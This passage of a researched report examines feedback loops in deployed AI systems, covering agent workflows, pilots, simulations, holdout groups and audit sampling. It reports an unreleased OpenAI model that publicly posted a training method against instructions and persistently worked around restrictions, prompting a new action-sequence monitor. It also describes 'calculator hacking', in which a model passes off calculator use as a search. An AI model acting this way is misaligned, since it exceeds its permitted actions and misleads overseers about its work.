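A pilot team can measure only the connections it knows about, so it misses undeclared consumers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model that developed a better training method for a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model then posted the method publicly, against its instructions. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, a model from the rival company Anthropic. This method was useful, but a flawed one could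 have spread the same way.

Test data can also hide a pilot's effects. TickIt's test, for example, contained only tickets that TickIt had already escalated. Baumann notes that when a speech recogniser fails non-native speakers and they stop using it, the fault may become hard to detect because later recordings come only from people who kept using it.

Even randomised A/B tests, which companies often use to compare two recommenders on different groups of users, can mislead. In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan and Lin (2023) point out that the two algorithms often share training data, so each learns partly from what the other showed people. They found that the resulting bias affected the results of a large test on a global recommender system.

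Suppose a new recommender serves 5% of users and trains on everyone's clicks, so about 95% of its data comes from users of the old one. After a full release, it would learn almost entirely from responses to its own choices, which the trial never tested. The company could keep the two groups' data separate, but *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) warns that each algorithm would then have less to learn from, particularly if few users get the new one.

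### How deeply developers connect models

Two 2026 studies examined how often a model's output can lead to an action without a person in between. They looked at the connections through which feedback loops form but did not count the loops themselves.

*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) analysed 6,003 public templates for n8n, a tool for connecting apps and language models with little or no programming. The study traced whether each model's output could reach an outside action, such as sending an email or updating a database.

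| Route from the model's output to an outside action | Share of workflows |
|---|---|
| Through a person's approval | 2.78% |
| Through automatic checks or other workflow logic | 41.80% |
| Directly | 26.52% |
| No route found | 22.71% |
| Model's place in the workflow could not be traced | 6.20% |

Some of the 167 workflows in the first row may also act without approval on other routes, because a workflow with several routes counted as having human approval if a person controlled any one of them. However, the search detected only explicit approval steps. One template has no such step but saves its email replies as drafts, so a person still decides whether to send them. Many public templates may be tutorials or demonstrations, and Tang and colleagues studied their designs, not what happened when companies ran them.

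Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, examined 40 popular open-source systems built around AI agents. They found 496 places where the code called a language model and traced 917 kinds of output. Of these, 48% could decide what the program did next or run as code. Including outputs that reach such a decision through another model raises the figure to 54%. Seventy-one percent of the outputs went only to the program or other models, so no person saw them before they took effect.

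More than half the outputs went to at least two kinds of destination. For instance, a program may carry out a model's command and also store it in the conversation that the model reads on its next call, which is when the feedback loop begins.

In six of the systems, models passed their output to one another in chains. The longest, in a research tool called STORM, had 12 steps. If each step read only the previous step's output, the chain would behave like a loop in which the model writes all the inputs. If each step also added 5% new error and kept 90% of the existing error, the error would reach about 36% by the twelfth step of a single run. The error would be lower if later steps could also consult the original sources.

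Checks between steps may not stop an error. STORM prompts a model to judge whether a user's topic is appropriate and answer "Yes" or "No". The program rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No", so a lowercase "no" or a refusal to answer counts as approval. Across the 40 systems, 82% of the calls had checks both before and after them, but only 5.3% met every requirement the researchers had worked out for them.

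These figures describe the routes an output can take through the code, not how often it takes them. The share of outputs that could affect a decision also varied between systems, from 0% to 100% among the software engineering agents.

### Loops that act at once

A loop with short cycles can do damage almost immediately. In Druck and Smith's simulations, a single self-authored article was sometimes enough to make the answers collapse. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes a similar problem in database work, where an agent makes an early mistake, treats the result as fact in later steps, and the system becomes "increasingly confident yet increasingly wrong" before the task is over.

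Some of these failures still depend on prolonged use, measured in conversational turns. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* reports that Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, went wrong in long conversations, a problem that testing had not revealed. A chatbot's earlier replies form part of its later input, so a long conversation can contain many feedback cycles in an afternoon. A test with short conversations would miss these failures, however many people took part.

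Damage therefore grows late when a model's share of the inputs rises gradually or each cycle takes months, but the loop itself may start the first time the system reads a stored answer. How soon people discover the damage depends mostly on whether anyone has an outside check. It is more useful to count cycles than months, because seven cycles can take two years in a document library and a few minutes in an agent's memory.

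### What a gradual release can teach

AI companies often release a system to a few users first, partly to find faults while the consequences are small. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes the company's view that the way to make the next system safe is to "learn from the current system".

OpenAI's experience with the model that posted its training method supports this view. Tests before internal release had not shown how persistently the model would work around restrictions, but limited, monitored use did. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. In July 2026, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier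 AI risk* (2026), a model had to pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before external release.

These failures came from one model's behavior, not from outputs that accumulated in records. But a staged release also limits damage from a feedback loop, even if nobody detects the loop. In the help-page example, a pilot with a 5% share adds only a quarter of a percentage point of error, and the company has few pages to correct if it stops after the pilot.

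#### Why a successful pilot may say little

The same small effect makes a pilot a poor guide to a full release. Suppose the company doesn't know whether inherited errors survive 80% of the time or always. At a 5% share, the total error settles at 5.21% in the first case and 5.26% in the second. At an 80% share, it settles at 13.9% or 25%. The company can't realistically tell from the pilot's error rate which of these to expect.

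The team would find few cases by tracing individual errors instead. If each new page draws on one earlier page, only two or three new pages in 1,000 would start from a mistake the model wrote.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that releasing a powerful system changes the environment it works in, so performance on past data may not predict performance after release. A system that does better in tests could even do worse in use if people or other systems respond to it. *CIRCLE* (2026) adds that most evaluations assess a model's immediate outputs, whereas changes in workflows, decision-making authority and people's skills take longer to develop.

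Limiting the number of users doesn't necessarily limit the depth of use. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* notes that models inside AI companies increasingly help to develop their successors. In June 2026, Anthropic said its model Claude had written more than 80% of the company's internal code. OpenAI said the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code had grown a hundredfold in six months. A model released first to employees may therefore start in one of the deepest integrations anywhere. This could reveal a loop early, but the loop could also affect the next model before anyone outside the company has used the current one.

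Internal use of AI models can also harm outsiders. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that such harm was like a new aircraft crashing onto bystanders during a test flight. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, staff at both companies were debating in November 2026 whether to keep future models for internal use only, and an Anthropic spokesperson said at the time that doing so would not make a model safe.

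#### Simulating deep use

A simulation could raise the model's share to 80% and run many cycles before a real company took the risk. The simulation would have to be closed-loop, meaning that the system's actions change its next inputs.

OpenAI's current method does this only in part. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a study of about 1.3 million past conversations. The researchers replaced an older model's reply with one from a new model and counted how often the new model misbehaved. The predicted rates typically differed from the rates after release by a factor of 1.5. For behaviours whose frequency changed substantially, the method predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests that used deliberately difficult prompts.

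Some prediction errors were much larger. "Calculator hacking" is an unwanted behaviour in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later finding 35.2.

The simulation stops after one reply, so it can't show how a user would react to the new model or what the model would then do. In early experiments, simulating several replies did not noticeably improve the predictions. Williams and colleagues also estimated the error caused by differences between people's conversations with the old model and those with the new one. If the simulation had otherwise been perfect, these differences would still have caused errors of up to a factor of about 2.5.

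That suggests users' reactions had a fairly modest effect on the behaviours studied, at least from one release to the next. But these experiments left out business accounts, coding agents, conversations with attached files, and requests from other companies' software, which are the uses where a model's output is most likely to enter an organisation's records. A separate experiment simulated coding agents at OpenAI, using 120,000 earlier sessions and a language model that imitated the tools' responses.

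Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, simulated a feedback loop for household robots that try to put objects where people will need them. The simulated resident followed a recorded routine, and a language model decided whether the resident would accept each of the robot's actions, undo it, or move the object somewhere else. Every five days, they retrained the robot on all the data so far, including its own actions. They tested two existing methods both in this simulation and with the usual offline test, which checks predictions against a fixed record of what people did. Scores are F1, where 1 is perfect.

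| Method | Offline test | Closed loop, resident reacts to the robot | Closed loop, resident keeps to the routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 0.634 | 0.216 | 0.264 |
| STREAK | 0.677 | 0.002 | 0.296 |
| Robot that knows the resident's future actions | Not tested | 0.617 | 0.651 |

The better method in the offline test became the worse one when the resident could react. The test was harder, since even a robot that knew the future scored only 0.617 in the same conditions, but that doesn't explain most of the fall in the scores. Patel and Chernova found that the robots' mistakes put objects in unfamiliar places, which led to more mistakes. Their method, which learned from the resident's corrections, scored 0.388 and reduced the resident's work by 17.7%.

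The result also depended heavily on how the resident was simulated. STREAK saved 20.3% of the resident's actions when the resident kept to the routine, but it added about 1.6 actions for every one in the normal routine when the resident could undo the robot's work. The researchers have not yet checked which simulated resident behaves more like a real person, and they kept the resident's goals fixed. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) warns that in a closed-loop simulation, even small errors in simulated users' responses can build up and give a misleading picture of long-term effects.

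A simulation of the help pages would have the same weakness. Its prediction of the error at an 80% share would depend on an assumption about how often staff correct an inherited mistake when the model writes most of the pages, and a pilot at a 5% share provides almost no evidence about that rate.

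## How to detect a loop and how to break it

A company can start looking for loops by listing its records, who writes and reads each one, and what the readers do with it. Part of the help desk's list might look like this:

| Record | Who writes it | Who reads it | What the readers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help pages | Assistant, staff | Assistant, employees, priority tool | Answer questions, reset passwords, rank tickets |
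| Urgency scores | Urgency model | Technicians, staffing forecast | Choose the next ticket, set the rota |
| Complaints | Employees | Urgency model | Train the next version |

A loop is any route from a record back to itself. The help pages have an obvious one, because the assistant both writes and reads them. The route from urgency scores to complaints is easier to miss because part of it runs outside the software, through the rota and waiting times. A list of database connections would omit that part, so the last column is needed to capture it.

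Undeclared consumers are programs that use a model's output without the knowledge of the team that runs the model. Asking teams what they use won't reveal these programs, but a company can find more of them by giving every program its own login, checking which logins read each record, and refusing access to programs without a named owner. These controls slow down teams with a good use for the data, and they don't stop someone from copying the model's scores into a spreadsheet that other programs read. There appears to be no published test of how many loops this method finds.

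Wager and colleagues' method can detect a loop that is missing from the map. It adds a small random amount to each prediction before release and checks whether later predictions correlate with these additions. Because the additions are unrelated to anything else, such a correlation can arise only if the released predictions affect the model's input. If adding two points to a score tends to raise the next score by one point, the loop gain is 0.5.

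The precision of this estimate depends on the size of the added noise relative to the ordinary variation in predictions. If the ordinary variation is twice as large as the noise, 10,000 predictions give a standard error of about 0.02, enough to detect a gain of 0.1. With 100 predictions, the standard error is 0.2, too large to detect the same loop. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) notes that the method can also expose "rogue" uses of a published prediction, though it doesn't identify who is responsible. The noise makes the predictions slightly worse, and a short test will miss a slow loop. The method also requires a numeric output to which noise can be added. For help articles, the nearest equivalent might be to vary some harmless wording and search for it later, but the search would miss paraphrases.

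### Comparing with people or models outside the loop

Finding a loop doesn't show how large its effect is. In the restaurant simulation, the researchers measured that effect with an out-of-loop control, which worked because nothing else about the simulated cities changed. In a real company, a model trained only once also misses new products and new kinds of fault, so comparing it with a retrained model mixes the effects of the loop with those of ordinary drift.

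Netflix runs live comparisons that look similar, but the one described in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) did not isolate the effect of feedback. It covered about 8.6 million subscribers over 60 days in 2025. One group kept the recommender as it stood at the start, and the other received every improvement released during the test. The second group watched 0.37% more hours, and its viewing was 1.2% less concentrated on a few titles. The improvements included new model designs and training methods, so the experiment measured the value of those updates.

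Comparisons between two versions of a system can also mislead when both train on shared data. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, report that a new thumbnail design at the games platform Roblox had no significant effect in tests before launch, but improved results in both phases of its release. They suggest that creators adapted their thumbnails to the design and that content it favoured gained more exposure. The later figures come from post-launch analyses, so other changes may have contributed. Training each version only on its own group's data would make the comparison fairer, but Zheng and Zhao warn that the cost can be prohibitive. They propose a cheaper stage in which each version serves half the users, to see whether the effect grows with exposure.

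#### Holdout groups in medicine

A holdout group consists of people whose treatment the model never influences. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes one for a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Doctors would treat a random group of patients without seeing the score, and the next version of the model would train only on that group.

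The researchers illustrate the danger of doing without one with the example of a patient whose risk of illness is 50% untreated and 10% treated. If doctors match the strength of treatment to the score, repeated retraining could settle at a score of 30%. The patient would then receive milder treatment than a 50% risk calls for and would have a 30% risk, so the score would look accurate. Training on patients who had a score but no treatment doesn't solve the problem, because doctors tend not to treat patients who look safe.

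A small holdout group produces a poor model, while a large one denies many patients the benefit of the score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the total cost grows no faster than the population to the power of two-thirds if the group's size is well chosen. For a population eight times as large, the cost would be about four times as large. They also gave numerical examples but did not run a trial in hospitals.

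*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) compares ways of choosing the holdout group. Random selection gives the most representative data, but asking for consent would probably undo this, because volunteers differ from other patients. Choosing whole hospitals or regions makes care depend on where people live. If going without the score could seriously harm patients, a holdout group may be unjustifiable even if they consent.

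### Randomising some decisions and recording the odds

The only way for a lender to learn whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid is to lend to some of them. It could approve a small random share of these applicants and record each one's probability of approval. Later calculations can then use inverse propensity weighting, which counts an approved applicant who had a one-in-20 chance as 20 similar applicants.

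The same method works for triage. Suppose the help desk's model sorts 1,000 tickets. Technicians read every ticket it rates urgent, a random half of the borderline ones and a random 5% of the rest.

| Model's rating | Tickets | Tickets read | Urgent tickets found | Weight | Estimated urgent tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 100 | 100 | 80 | 1 | 80 |
| Borderline | 100 | 50 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
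| Routine | 800 | 40 | 2 | 20 | 40 |

Technicians found 92 urgent tickets, and the model had rated 80 of them urgent, so its recall appears to be 87%. After weighting, the estimated total is 140 urgent tickets, which lowers the estimated recall to 57%. This estimate is also fragile, since it would have been 50% if technicians had found three urgent tickets in the last group instead of two.

*PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a live system at Pinterest that uses this calculation. A model judges the quality of posts that simpler software can't settle. It sends some to human reviewers and lets the rest through, and reviewers check a random sample of the posts it lets through. The system records each post's probability of being checked. The model let through 42% of the posts it judged, compared with 20% for the previous model, while the estimated miss rate fell slightly, to 13.2%.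 The engineers cap very large weights so that a few posts don't dominate the estimate, but this can bias it.

Gao and colleagues also used the recorded data to choose examples for monthly retraining, combining a representative sample with uncertain and recent cases. With half the posts let through, the average miss rate was 13.3%, compared with 17.7% when they retrained on a representative sample alone. They tested this by replaying six months of past data, so the result doesn't show how the retrained models would have changed later data in live use.

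Some recommenders also randomise part of what they show live users. *When Category Means Move* (2026) analyses KuaiRand, a public dataset from a video platform that inserted randomly chosen videos into people's recommendations. One version, KuaiRand-Pure, covers a limited pool of videos and has 893,793 records of random insertions, shown to about 27,000 users. It doesn't record which video each insertion replaced, so researchers can't compare the two directly to see how much the experiment worsened viewers' recommendations.

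Randomisation is safest when it gives some cases extra attention. Reading an extra routine ticket takes a few minutes, but ignoring a random share of emergencies could be disastrous. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) proposes a fairly mild version for hospitals, in which software randomly withholds some of its advice against ordering a laboratory test. Doctors decide as they normally would, and the hospital knows how likely each piece of advice was to be shown. The paper tested this only in a simulated deployment.

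### Auditing what the model passed over

Unlike a refused loan, a support ticket still exists after the model passes over it, so someone can read it later. The model's alerts are quick to check because there are few of them, but its misses are scattered among the much larger number of tickets it didn't flag.

TickIt left 18,054 tickets unescalated. If staff read a random 400 of them and found four that needed escalation, the estimated miss rate would be 1%, or about 180 tickets. The exact 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.3% to 2.5%, or about 50 to 460 tickets. If about 1,630 of TickIt's escalations were justified, its recall would then be between 78% and 97%. The Wilson interval, which *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (2026) uses for a similar estimate, would have a lower end of 0.4%, or about 70 tickets.

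That is still a wide range, but it rules out the earlier worst case, a recall of 64%. Reading 4,000 tickets and finding 40 misses would narrow the range to about 0.7% to 1.4%. If staff read 400 tickets and found none, there could still be about 165 misses.

Such an audit measures mistakes but corrects few of them. Reading 400 tickets would find only about 2% of the misses. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) notes that random checks can guarantee an error rate of at most 5% only by covering 95% of decisions, and tests methods that choose which decisions to check. A company can combine random and selective checks. Dell Technologies describes a system for classifying support cases in which experts check a sample of predictions every day. They draw 70% of the sample from low-confidence predictions, 10% from high-confidence ones and 20% at random. The random share matters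 because a model can make high-confidence mistakes about a new kind of fault.

Staff also need enough time to review cases. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) simulated an overloaded auditor, which reviewed 66% of cases instead of all of them but was about as good at spotting bias in the cases it reviewed. Reviewing the riskiest cases first recovered most of the lost coverage.

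#### Who should do the checking

Auditors should not see the model's verdict. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites a mammography study in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy. The paper also recommends checking a random sample of cases where the model and a second judge agree, since both may have made the same mistake.

Using a language model as the auditor is cheaper, but it can make the defect rate look too high or too low. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a model that judged the work of customer-facing agents caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. If such a model reports defects in 10% of cases, the true rate could be between 29% and 56%, depending on how many false alarms it raises. If it reports none, the true rate could be almost anything.

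False alarms cause the opposite problem when mistakes are rare, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out. Suppose 1% of unescalated tickets are urgent. A model that correctly flags 90% of these but wrongly flags 2% of the others would give an estimate of 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate. The company can correct for both kinds of error only if people have checked a sample of the model's judgements, including tickets it did not flag.

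### Weakening a harmful loop

Much of the evidence on remedies comes from simulations. In *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) searched for studies that had tested a remedy through repeated retraining or with live users. They found 24, all but two about recommenders. Fourteen used only simulations, seven only live tests, and three both. The live tests mostly measured performance, such as clicks, which a harmful loop can also increase.

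#### A fixed reference set

A reference set is a collection of cases whose answers people have checked. The company keeps it out of training and retrieval. If a model improves on live records but gets worse on the reference set, it may be learning from its own mistakes.

*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service assistant in live use whose developers held out 200 conversations for testing. An improved search model raised the share of conversations the assistant handled correctly from 86.5% to 88.5%, a difference of only four conversations. A set of this size can therefore reveal a large decline but not a gradual one.

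The results on those conversations also helped the developers choose a search model. Each such choice makes the set less independent, because the developers gradually select models that happen to suit it. The reference answers can also go out of date. If the company extends the life of temporary passwords from eight hours to 24, the correct answer will be marked wrong until someone updates the set. Staff therefore have to recheck old cases and add new ones, while keeping some hidden from the developers.

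#### Provenance labels and exclusion

A provenance label records who or what wrote an item and which sources it came from. SiriusHelper's procedures have one. With labels, a company can find every article based on a bad one or keep an assistant from retrieving its own drafts. But labels are easy to lose. If a technician pastes the assistant's answer into a ticket, the ticket system will probably record the technician as the author.

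Detectors of AI-generated material are unreliable when such material is rare, because many of their alerts will be false. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) tested detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images were AI-generated, about 87% of the alerts from a combination of detectors would be false, compared with 43% for the best single detector in that comparison. Text detectors have different error rates, but a larger share of their alerts will also be false when AI-generated text is rare. The share would be smaller in a document library written mostly by a model.

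Even perfect labels for machine-written text don't show whether a page is correct. Excluding all such text would have removed the procedures that helped Tencent's assistant diagnose difficult tickets. Giving it less weight keeps more of the benefit but lets some errors through, and the company has to choose the weight.

*Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows why removing only part of a record can also backfire. Models decided refund and claim requests under written policies after reading three similar past cases. On 65 close calls, changing the past decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate by 41.7 percentage points and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 32.7. If a model's own decisions became the next precedents, this would suggest a loop gain of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 on close calls. In a further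 run with DeepSeek, the effect was only nine points when the past cases closely resembled a different request.

Past cases can still bias a model when it sees their facts without the decisions. In that setup, DeepSeek approved 26.2 points less often when the past cases deserved approval than when they deserved denial, perhaps because the new request looked weak by comparison. The bias was about the same size whether human reviewers thought the new request should be approved or denied, so it did not simply correct mistakes. A company would need to test the effects of the facts and the decisions separately.

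#### Checks before storage

Requiring outside evidence before storing an item stops errors from entering the loop. In Wu and colleagues' system, records of failed conversations go to a review queue and can't change the help content directly. When a human support worker takes over a conversation, they see up to 50 possible help articles and mark the one that answers the question, or report that none does. Reviewers judged 89.5% of the new system's live answers correct, compared with 79.0% for the older system. The new system also had better search and explicit business rules, so the result doesn't show how much the review process contributed.

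The support worker also sees the assistant's attempted reply, which could influence their judgement. Hiding it until they have chosen an article would make the check more independent but slower. Another option is to show only the AI's more reliable suggestions. In an experiment with clinicians, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding some predictions reduced the harm from overreliance overall but led to more missed cases.

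#### Fixed versions for other systems

A team can also publish its output in numbered versions, so that other systems switch to a new version only after testing it. At the help desk, the staffing forecast would keep using the old urgency scores until its owners adjusted it, which would prevent the sudden shortage of technicians described earlier. Sculley and colleagues recommended this in 2015 and warned that old versions become stale and take work to maintain. Versioning only delays the loop, which resumes once the forecast adopts the new scores.

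### Keeping useful loops

Breaking every loop would stop a system from learning from its use. Krauth and colleagues point out that random recommendations would remove feedback from a recommender but make it unacceptably bad. Baumann notes that in engineering, a system with feedback can behave better than the same system without it. A thermostat, for example, works because it measures the temperature it changes.

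A loop that amplifies popularity can still help people find good products. Stoecker and colleagues observe that it is hard to tell whether an item is popular because of its quality or because the system promoted it. A platform could show the item to a random group of users who would not otherwise have seen it. If they like it too, the platform has some evidence of quality that didn't come from its own ranking.

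The same reasoning applies to text. At the help desk, a technician's correction gives the assistant new information, so blocking corrections would make it worse. An unchecked draft contains only the model's own output and whatever it took from other sources. The company could therefore let the assistant retrieve corrected articles but keep its unreviewed drafts out of the search index.
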